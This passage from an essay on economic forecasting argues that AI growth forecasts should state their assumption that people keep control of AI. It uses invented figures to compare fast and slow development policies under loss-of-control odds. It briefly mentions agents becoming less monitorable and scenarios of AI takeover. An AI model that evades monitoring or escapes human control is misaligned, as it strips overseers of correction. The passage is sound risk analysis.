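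This is a good reason to distrust any single value of *p*, but not to leave loss of control out of a study. Officials can't tell whether a policy would still work if the assumption of control were wrong until somebody works out what would happen in that case. The AI Futures Project adds that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

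Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they apply this mostly to misuse, and acknowledge that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default and that hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Resilience would also help after a loss of control, because more output would remain. A ministry can't see that benefit in a forecast that doesn't include a loss-of-control case.

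### Whether the subject distracts from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how AI affects people's rights, has a different objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that speculation about superintelligence takes attention and money away from harms such as discrimination. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to calculations in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs every present concern.

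They also think the focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter to anyone if it doesn't. Either way, the companies can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for what their products do now.

For a jobs forecast, the objection is that every page about losing control of AI leaves one page fewer for wages or unfair hiring software. This is a fair point about a 20-page report for a labor ministry, but a much weaker one against adding a sentence that says the forecast assumes control. A probability-weighted sum over 20 years of output also doesn't involve countless future generations, although Loi and colleagues could still object that its probabilities look more precise than they are.

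Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present problems. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. Participants remained very concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. But the experiments measured public concern, and Loi and colleagues also object to where funders and officials put their resources, where trade-offs are harder to avoid.

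Researchers who write about losing control of AI also make unstated assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material and political conditions that AI depends on, such as computer chips, investment and regulation. Most took a steady rise in AI's capabilities for granted. The search ended in September 2024 and left out the blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place, so the wider literature may discuss these conditions more often. Still, a paper that predicts a takeover without considering the supply of chips needs a scope statement as much as a growth forecast does.

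### When the policy changes the odds

Holding control fixed stops being fair when the forecaster uses the results to recommend a policy that affects control. The growth rates and probabilities in this example are invented. A government can develop AI quickly, with economic growth of 4% a year and an 85% chance that people still control AI after 20 years, or slowly, with growth of 3.5% and a 97% chance of keeping control.

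| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Output after 20 years if control holds (today = 1) | 2.19 | 1.99 |
| Chance that control holds | 85% | 97% |
| Expected output if losing control leaves nothing | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Expected output if losing control returns output to today's level | 2.01 | 1.96 |

A study that assumes AI stays under control would recommend the fast policy, which makes the economy about 10% larger than the slow policy does. If output after a loss of control counts as zero, expected output is 0.85 × 2.19 ≈ 1.86 under the fast policy and 0.97 × 1.99 ≈ 1.93 under the slow one, so the slow policy is better.

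In the milder case, the only harm from losing control is 20 years of lost growth. The fast policy is then better, and the study that assumed control gave the right advice. The two policies are equally good if a loss of control leaves output at about 56% of today's level. A reader who expects a worse outcome than that should prefer the slow policy, at least on these numbers.

The ranking also depends on whether the risk is one-time or ongoing. If the danger comes once, early on, and control is secure afterward, the fast policy's extra growth outweighs the slow policy's better odds after about 27 years, even if losing control leaves no output. But if the same danger is spread evenly over the years and continues, expected output grows by about 3.2% a year under the fast policy and 3.3% under the slow one, so the fast policy never catches up.

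These averages also treat a gamble as equal to a guaranteed result with the same average, so a cautious government would put a higher value on the slow policy than the table shows.

A forecaster can be useful without knowing the true odds of keeping control. If losing control leaves nothing of value and the slow policy has a 97% chance of keeping control, the fast policy is better only if its chance is above 88%. An economist could publish that threshold and leave safety specialists to debate whether the fast policy exceeds it.

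### When control gets harder as AI improves

Even a forecaster who recommends nothing can mislead readers by assuming that AI stays controllable in every scenario. Suppose output rises by 10% in a scenario with weak AI and doubles in one with powerful AI, and the chances of keeping control are 99% and 80%. If losing control reduces output to zero, expected output is 1.09 and 1.60 times the starting level, instead of 1.10 and 2.00. The correction is 1% for weak AI and 20% for powerful AI, so readers can't fix the forecast by taking the same percentage off both.

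Control doesn't have to get harder as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better AI also helps people detect deception, and that developers can inspect a system's internals. But AISI found that agents are losing many of the properties that make them monitorable. Until that changes, a forecaster who holds control fixed while capability rises should say that this assumption is less likely to hold in scenarios where AI improves faster.

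### When a narrow study looks like a broad one

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, sees two honest ways for an economist to study very advanced AI. One is to follow every consideration that could reverse the result, even if a question about property leads to questions about government and then military power. Kulveit thinks forecasts and policy advice need this approach, although it is hard and takes knowledge of several fields. The other is to build a narrow model, state all its assumptions, and work hard to explain where it applies.

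The mistake is to present a narrow study as a broad one. Economists rarely do this outright. More often, the paper makes a careful claim that follows from its assumptions, and then a blog post or summary repeats the conclusion without those assumptions. If a critic objects, the economist can point to the paper, but most readers saw only the summary.

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a hypothetical study that relies on ten assumptions. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

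The multiplication is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and assumptions about AI often aren't. If control holds, secure property rights and stable government also become more likely. Suppose the first assumption has a 60% chance of being right and each of the other nine has a 90% chance once those before it have held. The chance that all ten hold is then 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or about 23%. Assumptions can also work against each other, which would make the figure lower than 0.6%. The 60% is only an illustration, so 0.6% is not an estimate of the chance that a real forecast is right. Kulveit's broader point still holds, because even a 23% chance that the assumptions are right is a poor basis for a forecast presented as covering the future in general.

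An author can make a condition harder for others to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the number. In "AI will raise output by 10% if firms can still direct it", the condition adds only six words, and a journalist would have to cut them deliberately.

### What a scope statement should contain

For an invented growth forecast, a fair statement might read:

> AI raises national income by 10% by 2036 if people can still direct, correct and stop the AI systems that firms use. We have not estimated how likely this is, or what income would be if people lost that control. The condition is less likely to hold in our rapid scenario. Our comparison of the two subsidies is valid only if both have the same effect on the chance of keeping control and on how well the economy would cope if control were lost. If large firms repeatedly fail to stop their own AI agents, these figures will need revising.

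The statement defines control, because "we assume safe AI" could mean anything from accurate answers to the absence of hackers. It includes a date and a warning that the scenarios differ. It also identifies the comparison officials can rely on and the kind of event that should make them stop relying on the figures.

A longer report should explain why it holds control fixed. Acceptable reasons include "our mandate covers employment" and "we expect AI to remain a modest tool until 2036", the second of which readers can later check. If the report leaves the subject to specialists, it should name a study that estimates the economic cost of losing control, since safety reports rarely include such an estimate.

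Authors who know which way the assumption biases their results should say so, as Sytsma does for the comparison of tools and agents. If they recommend a policy that could itself make AI harder to control, they need both a scope statement and at least one case in which control fails, even if it is only a rough calculation like the one for the fast and slow policies.
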